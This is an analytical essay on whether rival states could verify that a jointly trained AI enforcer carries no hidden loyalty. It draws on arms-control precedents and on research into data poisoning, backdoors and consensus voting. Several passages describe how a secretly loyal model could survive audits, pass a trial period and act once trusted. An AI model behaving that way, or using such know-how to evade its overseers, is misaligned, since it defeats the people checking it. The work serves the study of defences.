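If there are ten devices and South dismantles the nine it doesn't use, North's best plan is to alter just one. It then succeeds 10 per cent of the time and gets caught the other 90 per cent. If South dismantles only one, North can alter five and succeed 28 per cent of the time. So the devices must be cheap enough to make ten and destroy nine, and simple enough that taking one apart reveals what it does.

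Picking one of ten copies of an enforcer at random would not help, because the weights files are identical and a hidden loyalty in one would be in all of them. The builders could instead train ten enforcers from different random seeds and draw one by lot. This would help if North had tampered with a single run, but it would cost ten times as much, and poisoned data would reach all ten. Random selection still works on things that North supplies in large numbers and has to corrupt one at a time, so a lottery over documents makes sense.

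Other information barriers compare each warhead with a template, a measurement of a warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine. To find such a warhead, South might choose a missile at random and watch North's crew remove its warhead, since North is unlikely to have armed its missiles with dummies. It is hard to think of an equivalent for an enforcer. South would need a model that both sides knew had no hidden loyalty, and if they had one, they could use it as the enforcer.

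### Processors older than the problem

Kütt and Glaser took simplicity much further than earlier teams. They built their prototype from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern one has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors.

The 6502 processor's age matters as much as its simplicity, because nobody making one forty years ago could have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that didn't exist yet. A weak processor also leaves little room for hidden software. The prototype's own program takes up about 4,000 bytes, less than two pages of plain text.

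The device records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two or three minutes in a realistic inspection, and sorts them into 12 bands by energy. It then compares the count in each band, M, with the template's count, T:

χ² = sum over the 12 bands of (M − T)² ÷ T

If the template has 400 counts in a band, a measurement of 420 adds 1 to the total and a measurement of 500 adds 25. The object passes if the total is below a threshold the parties have negotiated. Kütt and Glaser made a template from cobalt-60, then took 150 measurements of the same source and 150 with a little caesium-137 added. The device clearly separated the two groups, but these were small laboratory sources, and it has not yet been shown to work on a warhead.

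The argument from age applies only to the old parts. Two new circuit boards connect the computer to the detector, and a hidden switch on either could falsify the data before it reached the processor. The designs of both boards are public, and Kütt and Glaser suggest replacing the one ready-made power module with simpler parts. Factories also still make the 6502, so inspectors would have to confirm that a given chip is old or compare it with the known design under an X-ray microscope. The researchers leave both methods to future work.

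Such a processor is far too slow to run an enforcer or even to fingerprint one. It performs about a million cycles a second, so if fingerprinting took 1,000 cycles a byte, a ten-terabyte file of weights would take more than 300 years. To fingerprint the weights, the builders would need a newer chip that is harder to inspect. The argument from age is easier to apply to training data, where it is a reason to prefer old archives.

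### Crypto AG, the neutral supplier

A government that can't make its own cipher machines may prefer to buy them from a country with no stake in its quarrels. Many bought from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring) describes as among the most reputable in the market. In June 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence agency, secretly bought the company. Each held half the shares until the CIA became the sole owner in 1994, according to Crypto Museum. SecurityWeek reports that the firm supplied some 120 countries between the Second World War and the start of this century, including Iran, India and Pakistan, and that its secret owners rigged the equipment so they could easily read the messages.

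Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* notes that the company went into liquidation in 2018. Journalists revealed the full story in February 2020, almost fifty years after the purchase.

A suspicious customer could check that one machine correctly deciphered what another had enciphered. It could also check that the output looked random, with no letter appearing too often. A rigged machine can pass both tests. Many cipher machines combine the message m with a stream of random-looking digits k:

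enciphered text = m ⊕ k

The stream depends on a secret setting that the customer chooses. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, but a flaw in the design lets anyone who knows about it search only 2⁴⁰. At a million guesses a second, the full search would take about 40 quadrillion years and the shortened one 13 days. The enciphered text would look equally random with or without the flaw. The customer could have found the flaw only by studying the design itself, with mathematicians about as good as those who had weakened it. A government with such mathematicians could probably have designed its own machine.

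Iran went beyond testing in 1992, when it arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, and held him for nine months. He couldn't tell his interrogators who owned the company because he didn't know. Similarly, if North had planted a loyalty in the enforcer without most of its engineers knowing about it, those engineers might honestly deny it. Interviews and lie detectors would be of little use to South unless it happened to question one of the few people involved.

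The weakness also helped a state that had not planted it. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation), found that from autumn 1993 Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information that foreign services owned the company and that it exported "weak" machines. The Swiss service then began collecting technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages too. North would run the same risk if it planted a simple trigger phrase in the enforcer, because anyone who learned the phrase could use it. This risk might deter North somewhat, but it wouldn't apply to a flexible loyalty that served only North.

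The states whose messages the owners had read said very little after the revelations. Swissinfo suggests that any comment would have meant admitting negligence. Officials who had recommended the enforcer to their government would have a similar reason not to look hard for a flaw in it. Because both the culprit and the victim may prefer to keep quiet, known cases are also a poor guide to how often this kind of spying happens.

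Crypto AG shows the risk of relying on neutral outsiders. A chip or auditor from a third country is useful in addition to each builder's own checks. But if both builders rely on it instead of their own checks, anyone who secretly controls the outsider could deceive them both.

### The embassy in Moscow

The United States began building a new embassy in Moscow in 1979. Soviet workers made many of its concrete parts off-site, where Americans couldn't watch them. American officials accepted this because they expected to find and remove any listening devices later. In 1985, after finding devices built into the structure, they stopped the Soviet workers' construction.

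Inspectors who found some of the devices couldn't be sure they had found them all. Even after Vadim Bakatin, then head of the Soviet security service, gave the American ambassador plans of the listening system in December 1991, the Americans had no independent way to know whether the plans were complete. If North admitted to planting one trigger in the enforcer, South would likewise have no way to know whether there was a second.

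In the end, the Americans took off the top two floors and built four new ones, using American workers and materials shipped from the United States. The building opened in 2000, more than twenty years after work began.

The builders of an enforcer could avoid the original mistake by watching every part of the model being made. The American remedy of keeping secrets on trusted floors would be harder to copy, because a model's weights don't divide into separate areas like floors and a loyalty could be spread across a great many weights. The closest equivalent would be to return to the last checkpoint that both sides trust and repeat the later training with replacement data. This would help only if South knew roughly when the tampering began. If North had poisoned the text used at the start of pretraining, there would be no trustworthy checkpoint to return to.

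### Reading Huawei's source code

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, supplied much of the equipment in Britain's networks. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre belonged to Huawei, but its staff of about 40 had to pass the same security vetting as British intelligence officers. From 2014 an oversight board supervised its work. The head of Britain's cyber security agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

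The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". A year later, the Board reported "only limited assurance" in its *Annual Report 2018*.

One reason was that Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the source code. When the company delivered the code again, every new package contained more than before. The other was that the examiners couldn't match the source code to the products. They had to compile the code themselves and get a program equivalent to the one in the network, which amounts to a reproducible build. Huawei and the centre had tried this with four products and succeeded with one.

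After eight years, the examiners still couldn't be confident that the code they read was the code in use, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* blamed Huawei's way of building software. Some of the tools gave different results from the same input, and the centre couldn't easily recreate many of the computer set-ups in which Huawei had used them. The centre could rebuild only one product, and network operators couldn't install it because it depended on versions of other software that they didn't have.

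They had learned a great deal about its quality, though, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone. The NCSC believed these defects came from poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. So the centre couldn't complete its checks even though, as far as the NCSC could tell, nobody was trying to obstruct them. A planted flaw could also have passed for an ordinary mistake among the hundreds. The builders of an enforcer should therefore reject any training run with missing or confused records, whether or not they suspect sabotage.

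The matching did improve. By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre had verified eight builds, but only as a "bespoke project", and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep it up. The examiners also had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* records a promise from Huawei to make all the network products it sold in Britain verifiable from December 2020. Planning for verification at the start is much easier than adding it to a working system later, and the builders of an enforcer would have only one product to verify. They should still limit how often they update it, since each update would need its own verification.

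The centre also depended on the company it was examining. Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested in 2020, and a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. The board was satisfied that the late deliveries had done no harm, but objected to the limit. In a joint project, South should hold its own copies of everything from the start, so it never has to ask North for them.

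British policy then changed because of American trade restrictions, not a hidden backdoor. In May 2020, the United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei, which was already replacing American components. The NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some of the products and advised operators to stop buying them. In July, the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. After years of examination, the British knew about particular products with particular parts, but much less about what would replace them. An enforcer might face the same problem if a trade dispute forced the builders to move it to different chips.

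### What a trained model lacks

In some respects a trained model is easier to examine than any of this equipment. Copies cost almost nothing to make, and South can keep one for as long as it likes without waiting for North to open a container. South can also test a copy in ways that would destroy a physical device, then start again with another.

But the main obstacle in these cases was understanding the equipment, not getting access to it. Crypto AG's customers had the machines in their own buildings, and the British had the source code. An enforcer with five trillion weights would have more than a billion times as many weights as the 6502 has transistors. Engineers know what each of those transistors does, but nobody knows what most of the weights in a large model do.

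Rivals have shared sensitive technology successfully when they could understand it completely. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. Soviet engineers could also build their own from the designs, so they didn't have to trust any American part.

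The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, gave the observed country a similar choice. The country could inspect the visiting aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft for the visitors to use.

North and South would follow the same pattern if each ran the training on its own machines, but this wouldn't protect South from poisoned data. An engineer can understand the whole design of a simple lock, but nobody can predict everything a model will learn from its training data.

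Bucknall and colleagues list backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure among the risks of cooperating with a rival. They also find that verification research may be one of the more suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. North and South might therefore develop their checking tools together before they try to build an enforcer. That would show, with much less at stake, whether their engineers can agree on what counts as a clean device.

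The builders could also give the enforcer less to do. If a rule only limits a site's power draw to 50 megawatts, a meter and a device about as simple as Kütt and Glaser's could apply it, and both sides could take spare devices apart. The builders would need a trained model only for cases that call for judgement, such as deciding whether to believe North's story about a faulty meter. A hidden loyalty would be most useful to North in those cases, but South would at least know where to concentrate its tests.

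## Can the project be arranged so that one honest builder is enough?

One honest builder is enough to ensure that the random numbers used in training are random, but not to keep a hidden loyalty out of the enforcer. If each side builds its own enforcer and the two vote, a lone honest builder can either protect itself from false punishment or stop its rival from escaping punishment, depending on the voting rule, but no rule lets it do both. Other arrangements reduce what a disloyal builder could gain, but they require more money, more time or some loss of capability.

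### A secret that one person can destroy

Cryptographers sometimes hold a ceremony whose result is safe if even one participant is honest. The developers of the digital currency Zcash held one in October 2016. Zcash's private transactions use zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on public numbers that all users share. Making those numbers in the ordinary way also creates a private key, and anyone with it could counterfeit the currency. Electric Coin Co.'s *The Design of the Ceremony* describes how six people in six places each made part of the public numbers from a private share of the key, then destroyed that share. An attacker would have needed all six shares. The participants used new computers that had never been online, and passed messages to them on write-once discs so that investigators could later check what had gone in.

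A two-person example in NCC Group's *security considerations of zk snark parameter multi party computation* shows the principle. Alice picks a secret random number s₁ and publishes s₁·g, where g is a public starting point. Bob picks s₂ and publishes

s₂ · (s₁ · g) = (s₁s₂) · g

Nobody can feasibly work back from the published value to s₁s₂. If Alice destroys s₁, Bob can't reconstruct the product even if he keeps s₂. Similarly, the joint coin toss for the enforcer's seed gives a random result if at least one builder honestly picks a random number.

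Because Bob goes second, he could ignore Alice's value and publish b·g. He would then know the whole secret, b. A ceremony therefore needs a check that each participant built on the previous contribution. Baghery (2025) argues that either every user or all the participants should verify the final result.

Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had doubted the ceremony before taking part in it, pointed out that all six participants ran the same software. He knew of no independent audit of how it had been built, and a flaw in it could have defeated all six even if they were honest. Todd later took down his criticism while he looked into questions about the builds, but two rivals should still each write their own software. Electric Coin Co. also concedes that outsiders have no proof that the six didn't collude. Coin Bureau's *What is the ZCash Ceremony?* reports that Zcash's next ceremony had about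 90 participants, which makes collusion harder.

Training has no step like Alice's multiplication. Each example changes the weights slightly, and the changes add up. South's honest documents would cancel North's poisoned ones only if they happened to counteract the hidden behaviour, and South can't target a behaviour it doesn't know about. In experiments by Souly's team, 250 poisoned documents were enough however much clean text surrounded them. A ceremony also has a much easier goal, because any random number will do. An enforcer has to know about northern data centres, and much of that knowledge has to come from North.

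### Separate enforcers that vote

Each side could instead build its own enforcer, and the two enforcers could vote on every case. South would no longer need to inspect North's training, but it would need a voting rule that limits what a disloyal enforcer can do.

Suppose that an honest enforcer catches 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly reports one in 1 per cent of innocent cases, and that the enforcers make their mistakes independently. North's enforcer may be disloyal, in which case it always clears North and always condemns South. (The figures are invented.)

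| Votes needed to punish | Chance of catching a violation by North | Chance of punishing South wrongly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 81% if both are honest, 0% if North's is disloyal | 0.01% if both are honest, 1% if North's is disloyal | Deadlock when they disagree |
| Either of two | 99% if both are honest, 90% if North's is disloyal | 2% if both are honest, 100% if North's is disloyal | Each side can punish the other at will |
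| Two of three | 97% if all are honest, 81% if North's is disloyal | 0.03% if all are honest, 2% if North's is disloyal | A third builder that both sides trust |

If North's enforcer is disloyal, it can block any punishment of North when both enforcers must agree, and it can attack South at any time when one vote is enough. Requiring two votes out of three works fairly well if only one enforcer is disloyal. But if South's enforcer is disloyal too, the two always vote against each other, and the third builder decides every case alone.

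More enforcers don't remove the problem. Suppose there are n of them, punishment takes q votes, and d are disloyal to the rest in the same way. To stop those d from punishing an innocent party, q must be greater than d. To let the honest ones punish a guilty party, q can't be more than n − d. Both conditions hold only if

n ≥ 2d + 1

so a majority must be honest. One honest enforcer among several is never enough.

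The builders could require one vote for an inspection and two for a punishment. South's enforcer could then always send inspectors to a northern site, and North's enforcer couldn't punish South on its own. North could still pester South with pointless inspections, so each side would need a yearly limit. The enforcers could still deadlock over punishment, but both governments would at least have the inspectors' findings.

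Mistakes are less independent than the table implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small sample of 46 science questions, that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were sometimes confident in the same wrong answer.

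If half of the false alarms in the example were common to both enforcers, they would wrongly agree to punish South in about 0.5 per cent of cases, fifty times the figure in the table. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) proposes majority votes among AI systems to remove effectively random changes in their values, but voting can't correct a bias they all learned from the same public text. Shared errors would help South in one way, because honest enforcers would disagree less often and a disagreement would be more suspicious.

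Separate enforcers also cost at least twice as much, and South's enforcer would have less information about northern equipment if North withheld its data. North would have a reason to withhold it, since a less capable southern enforcer would miss more of North's violations.

### Stopping a false ruling without being able to make a true one

Enforcers can also combine their rulings by comparing probabilities. In Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, the method takes k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe, without knowing which. It draws an answer from one model at random, asks every model how likely it was to give that answer, and accepts the answer with probability

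(average of the s lowest probabilities) ÷ (average of all k probabilities)

If the method has accepted no answer after R rounds, it gives none. Kalai and colleagues prove that its chance of giving a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. This holds even for s = 1, so one honest model is enough to limit the harm. But when s = 1, one dishonest model can force the method to give no answer.

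Suppose North has broken the agreement. South's honest enforcer assigns a probability of 99 per cent to "violation" and 1 per cent to "no violation", while North's assigns the reverse. Whichever answer the method draws, the lower probability is 1 per cent and the average is 50 per cent, so it accepts the answer 2 per cent of the time. After ten rounds there is an 82 per cent chance of no ruling, a 9 per cent chance of the right one and a 9 per cent chance of the wrong one. The guarantee holds, because the 9 per cent chance of a wrong ruling is less than ten times the 1 per cent that South's enforcer assigned to that answer, but North probably escapes.

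The method suits outputs that an honest model would almost never produce, such as a program with a deliberate flaw. The builders might use it for code that the enforcer writes. But Kalai and colleagues warn that the outputs of honest language models may overlap so little that the method often gives no answer. Cui, Fu and colleagues also found, in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, that the method often abstains and that it becomes highly vulnerable when someone manipulates the unsafe models.

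### Models trained on separate portions of the data

Voting can also limit the effect of poisoned data within a single project. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided the training examples into k portions, trained a separate model on each, and had the models vote. A fixed rule assigned each example to a portion using only the example's contents. One added example therefore affects one portion, and at worst changes one vote. Leaving aside ties, the verdict can't change as long as the number of examples added or removed is no more than

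(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poisoned examples look like, so it covers the harmless-looking ones that filters miss. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that it covers backdoors if the attacker can plant them only through training data.

The early results came from small image classifiers. Levine and Feizi split 60,000 handwritten digits into 3,000 portions and could guarantee at least half of the verdicts against 509 added or removed images, with 93 per cent accuracy. Colour photographs were harder to classify. With 50,000 of them split into 50 portions, the same guarantee covered only nine images, and accuracy was 70 per cent. With 250 portions, each model saw too few photographs, so the guarantee fell to five images and accuracy to 56 per cent.

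Ghitu and Wicker extended the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). They split 50,000 examples of choosing a software tool into 500 portions and fine-tuned a separate billion-weight model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the models' vote switch to a different valid tool. The vote was correct 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, though using 500 GPUs could avoid the delay.

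A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents therefore takes at least 501 models, all voting the same way. If the builders split the pretraining data this way, each model would get about 200 billion of the 100 trillion tokens and would be far less capable than one trained on everything. Ghitu and Wicker avoided this by splitting only the fine-tuning data. But all 500 of their models started from the same base, so anything planted in pretraining would be in all of them. A much better method may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting over portions is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model is trained in the most data-efficient way.

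The guarantee also covers only a limited number of poisoned examples, and North might supply half of the data. The usual rule for dividing the examples would spread North's contribution over all the portions, so every model could learn the same loyalty. The builders would have to divide the data by supplier instead. Some models would then be trained on North's data and others on South's, which would lead to the same deadlocks as having two separate enforcers.

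### Keeping only what both sides' data teach

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) assume that a supplier may have corrupted everything it contributed. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each supplier's data. These "teacher" models then jointly write new answers to the training questions, and a fresh copy of the base model learns from those answers.

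One version keeps a change from the base model only if every teacher has moved in the same direction, and then keeps only the smallest change. If the base model gives a word a probability of 10 per cent, North's teacher gives it 40 per cent and South's gives it 15 per cent, the result is 15 per cent. If South's teacher had stayed at 10 per cent, the result would be 10 per cent. The method then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent. South's data can therefore block a change that only North's data would produce, even if nobody has noticed that change.

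The researchers tested this on models with seven or eight billion weights. In one experiment, two datasets of number sequences carried hidden preferences for pandas and eagles, and both also taught the model to end its answers with a joke. The final model kept the joke in 86 per cent of answers, while its preference for the two animals rose by about half a percentage point. In another experiment, three of the four teacher models were trained on bad medical advice, and one clean teacher was enough to keep bad answers to between 2.5 and 5 per cent. Pooling the data or averaging the teachers' weights preserved more of the harm.

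This method comes closest to making one honest builder enough, but it has a serious drawback for an enforcer. If only North's data explain how northern meters fail, the method will discard that knowledge along with any poison. Requiring only three of four teachers to agree would save knowledge that one supplier lacks, but it would also let in harm that three share. Under that rule, bad medical answers rose from 1 in 80 with one bad teacher to 36 in 80 with three. Two rivals can't use such a compromise, because the only alternative to requiring both to agree is accepting what either one teaches.

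The base model has to be clean as well, because the method falls back on it whenever the teachers disagree. Narang and colleagues tested the method only for fine-tuning on example answers, not for pretraining or reinforcement learning. They also haven't tested it against suppliers who know the rule and design their data around it, as North would. One supplier posing as several could fake agreement among the teachers, which matters if other states contribute data and some of them depend on North.

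### Several runs and a lottery

The builders could draw one of ten enforcers by lot, as with the warhead-checking devices. If North had tampered with one run, it would have only a 10 per cent chance of success. The builders should hold the draw only after all the runs have finished, or North would know which run to corrupt.

A majority vote among the same ten enforcers would work better than the lottery, since one disloyal vote would rarely matter, but the lottery leaves the builders with only one model to run. Both methods require ten training runs, which at 100 days each would take almost three years on the same machines. The builders could save most of that time by repeating only the fine-tuning, but then all ten enforcers would share any hidden loyalty in the pretrained model.

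Neither method helps against poisoned data that every run shares. The builders could leave North's documents out of half the runs, which would cut the chance of drawing an enforcer trained on them to 50 per cent. But the candidates from those runs would know much less about northern sites, and North would presumably want South's documents left out of half the runs too.

### Who trains last

If the builders take turns at fine-tuning, the last one has an advantage similar to Bob's. A ceremony can require Bob to prove that he built on Alice's number. If South went last, it could similarly prove that it had started from North's checkpoint, but that wouldn't show that its own training was harmless.

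The builders could hide which round of training is the last by using a jointly generated random number after each round to decide whether to stop. If the chance of stopping were one in ten, neither side could count on having the final turn. But training would take ten rounds on average, and each round could weaken skills learned in earlier ones. The uncertainty also might not deter North much, because some backdoors survive later training.

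The two sides could also avoid a last turn by each fine-tuning a copy of the same checkpoint and then combining the copies. Averaging their predictions would leave much of a planted behaviour in place. If North's copy excuses a violation 60 per cent of the time and South's 2 per cent, the average is 31 per cent. The method of Narang and colleagues would remove more of the planted behaviour, but it would also discard what only one side's training had taught. If the builders can't accept that loss, they will have to run the final round together.

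### A neutral builder

A builder from a third country would have less reason to favour North or South, and both rivals could inspect its work. But either rival might bribe its engineers, threaten its government or place an agent on its staff. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm whose customers thought it was neutral.

North and South would therefore have to check the neutral builder as thoroughly as they would check each other, with a jointly drawn seed, a witnessed run and a rerun on their own machines. Using a neutral builder would save little work and add another party that could plant a hidden loyalty. The builder's reputation is a poor substitute for these checks. Zooko Wilcox, who organised the Zcash ceremony, chose five people he trusted, and acknowledged that anyone who didn't know them might want further safeguards.

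There may also be no suitable candidate. American and Chinese organisations train most of the largest models, and a third country would probably depend on America or China for chips, software or a base model. An enforcer that country built alone might be less capable than the systems it had to police. A neutral party would be more useful in a smaller role, such as building the third enforcer in a two-of-three vote. Its enforcer could then decide a case only when the other two disagreed, although between rivals those might be the cases that matter most.

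### Narrow powers and a trial period

The builders could also give each state less to gain from corrupting the enforcer. If the enforcer could cut off a state's chip supply for only 30 days unless both governments agreed to an extension, a false ruling against South would stop its supply for a month. This limit would weaken deterrence, because North could refuse to extend a justified penalty against itself.

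Limits on punishment don't stop the enforcer from shielding North, because it can do that by taking no action. To guard against this, each state could keep the right to order a few inspections a year without the enforcer's consent. South could then send inspectors to a northern site during a border crisis even if the enforcer blamed a faulty sensor. The inspections would be intrusive, and the governments would have to settle any disputes over the findings, which is part of the work they wanted the enforcer to do.

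In a trial period, the enforcer would issue rulings that nobody had to obey, and both sides would compare them with their own judgement. This would be a good way to find accidental slants and open bias. After 1,000 rulings without a serious error, the builders could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious errors in similar cases was below 0.3 per cent. They would learn little about how the enforcer would rule in a border crisis unless one occurred. If such crises come about once a decade, a two-year trial has an 18 per cent chance of including one. During those two years, the agreement would have no enforcer, and the model would fall behind the systems it was meant to police.

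An enforcer with a flexible loyalty could also wait for the trial to end before acting on it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a similar danger, in which military robots pass security tests and then help to seize power after entering service. Resetting the enforcer to the same tested state before each case would stop it from remembering how long the trial had lasted, but the case file might still reveal whether its rulings were binding. Expanding its powers in stages has the same weakness, because a disloyal enforcer would gain most by ruling fairly until it had all its powers.

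## How much confidence would be enough, and could rivals reach it?

North and South could never be certain that the enforcer had no hidden loyalty, so they would have to decide how much doubt to accept. Two simple calculations can help. The first gives the chance of detection at which planting a loyalty would no longer be worthwhile for North, and the second gives the risk South still faces if its checks find nothing. Both depend on how likely the checks are to catch a state doing its best to hide a loyalty, which nobody can measure, so the figures used here are illustrative.

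### When cheating stops paying

Suppose North gains G if it plants a loyalty that South doesn't find, and loses L if South finds it in time. If the chance of detection is d, cheating pays on average when

(1 − d) × G > d × L

Deterring North therefore requires

d > G ÷ (G + L)

If G equals L, d has to be above 50 per cent, and if G is ten times L, above about 91 per cent. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth for an enforcer, because North could gain far more from controlling the system in a crisis than it would lose if exposed.

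If South rechecks a tenth of the training run, it has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a single altered segment. That chance would deter North only if exposure would harm it more than nine times as much as success would benefit it.

The builders can reduce G, for instance by giving the enforcer narrow powers. They can also make a planted loyalty less likely to work. If an undetected loyalty works only with probability s, North's expected gain from it falls to s × G. With s at 20 per cent and G still ten times L, the required d drops from 91 to 67 per cent. A safeguard can therefore help deter North even if it never catches anything. Removing a suspicious source of data and running the last round of training together both have this effect.

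Banerjee (2026) points out in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that training is also unreliable for the attacker. Someone who wanted a model loyal to Kim Jong Un might get one that favours authoritarian governments in general, which would be easier to notice. But Banerjee sees little evidence so far that this would hinder an attacker.

Whether North is deterred depends on its own estimate of d, which may differ from the true figure. South's secret audit methods might catch North, but they can't deter it unless North believes they work. South could show that they work without revealing them, by finding loyalties that a neutral team had planted in test models.

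### What a clean result leaves

South also needs to know what to believe when its checks find nothing. Let q be the chance, in South's view, that North has planted a loyalty. If the checks never raise a false alarm, the earlier formula for a clean audit simplifies to

q(1 − d) ÷ (1 − qd)

With q at 30 per cent, the remaining risk is about 18 per cent if d is 50 per cent and 4 per cent if d is 90 per cent. A check can therefore be good enough to deter North and still leave South badly worried. If G equals L, a d slightly above 50 per cent means North should expect to lose by cheating, but South would still put the chance of a hidden loyalty at nearly one in five.

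Deterrence should also lower q, because North is less likely to cheat if it expects cheating to leave it worse off. If South's initial suspicion were only 5 per cent, a clean result at d = 50 per cent would reduce it to 2.6 per cent. But South can't simply assume that deterrence has lowered q, because it would be guessing how much North values a decisive advantage, and North may know a way of hiding the loyalty that South has not considered.

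### Checks that share a blind spot

Several mediocre checks can add up to a good one. If three independent checks each catch half of all planted loyalties, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5 per cent

With q at 30 per cent, a clean result from all three leaves a risk of about 5 per cent. But if all three miss the same half, d stays at 50 per cent and the risk stays at 18 per cent.

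A partly shared blind spot also limits how much further checks can help. Suppose one in five planted loyalties escapes every check, and each check still catches half of the total. Three checks together catch about 76 per cent, and adding more of the same kind can't raise that above 80 per cent.

Fingerprints, training logs, reruns and a second set of chips are largely separate protections against an undeclared round of training, but none of them can detect poisoned documents that both sides accepted.

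North also chooses how to cheat. If South would catch 95 per cent of secret training runs but only 20 per cent of well-disguised poison in the data, North will poison the data, and the d that matters is 20 per cent. Better witnessing of the training run would not help South until it improved its defence against poisoned data.

### Why nobody can measure detection

For some treaties, engineers can calculate the chance of detection. *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Allan Krass's 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of underground nuclear tests. Scientists know how a seismic signal weakens with distance and how much background noise each station has, so they can work out how likely a network is to detect an explosion of a given size.

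There is no such physics for hidden loyalties. In tests, auditors have caught anywhere from almost none of the planted models to all of them, depending on what the auditors knew and whether anyone had tried to fool them. Much of the evidence concerns fixed backdoors, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that this research is not enough for loyalties.

Real cases don't help much either, because a state that has a good method of planting loyalties won't publish it.

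The best substitute is a contest between attackers and auditors. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the American government organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies, and private security firms try to poison frontier models. Each builder could run similar exercises on trial versions of the enforcer. If South's own attackers got past its auditors 60 per cent of the time, and North's attackers were at least as good, then d would be no higher than about 40 per cent.

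A contest can't provide a comparable lower limit. If South's auditors caught all 29 independently planted loyalties, South could be 95 per cent confident that they would catch at least 90 per cent of loyalties that the same attackers planted in the same way. But South would learn nothing about methods those attackers hadn't thought of.

### "Adequate" and "effective"

American governments faced a similar problem with nuclear treaties. SALT II, signed in 1979, was meant to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Officials spoke of "adequate" verification and expressed adequacy as a level of confidence, from very low to high (Congressional Research Service, 1982). According to the CIA's *SALT II*, the United States could miss some small breaches as long as it detected, in time to respond, a secret attempt to deploy weapons in strategically significant numbers or lesser signs that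 the Soviet Union meant to abandon the limits.

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes this as a stricter test that gave more emphasis to on-site inspections. Eugene Rostow, who ran Reagan's arms control agency, wanted verification to reveal real threats in time and to make ambiguous situations less likely. Krass thought the new word was mostly symbolic, since governments still had to decide how much ambiguity they could tolerate.

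He was harsher about critics who wanted proof that no violation existed. No evidence can prove that, so their standard would rule out any treaty. A builder that insists on proof that the enforcer has no hidden loyalty would rule out any enforcer for the same reason. Harack and colleagues add that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They attribute the relatively high certainty achieved under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to years of negotiation and a tight focus on one kind of activity.

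Both calculations above also appear in the old debate. Krass asked whether a secret nuclear test should face a 90 per cent chance of detection, which would reassure the other side, or whether 30 per cent would be enough to deter a cheat. He found no objective answer, because the choice depends on how hostile the parties are and what a successful violation would achieve. By the deterrence formula, 30 per cent is enough only if the cheat would lose, if caught, more than 2.3 times what it stood to gain.

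He had little faith in such formulas, and thought that game theory had to simplify real verification problems so much that it became useless for solving them. His objection is fair here too, because the formulas use a single G and a single L for North, while its generals and diplomats might put very different values on both. The formulas are better for working out which changes would help than for deciding when South should sign.

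### A betrayal that comes once

Small violations often mattered little when both sides already had huge arsenals. Under one proposed ban on producing nuclear explosives, verification would count as adequate if it had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Production below that rate would hardly have changed the military balance. But that standard looked much worse politically, because even one per cent of the stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, President Carter's former defence secretary, expected that a president who accepted such a figure would be on the front page of the *New York Times*.

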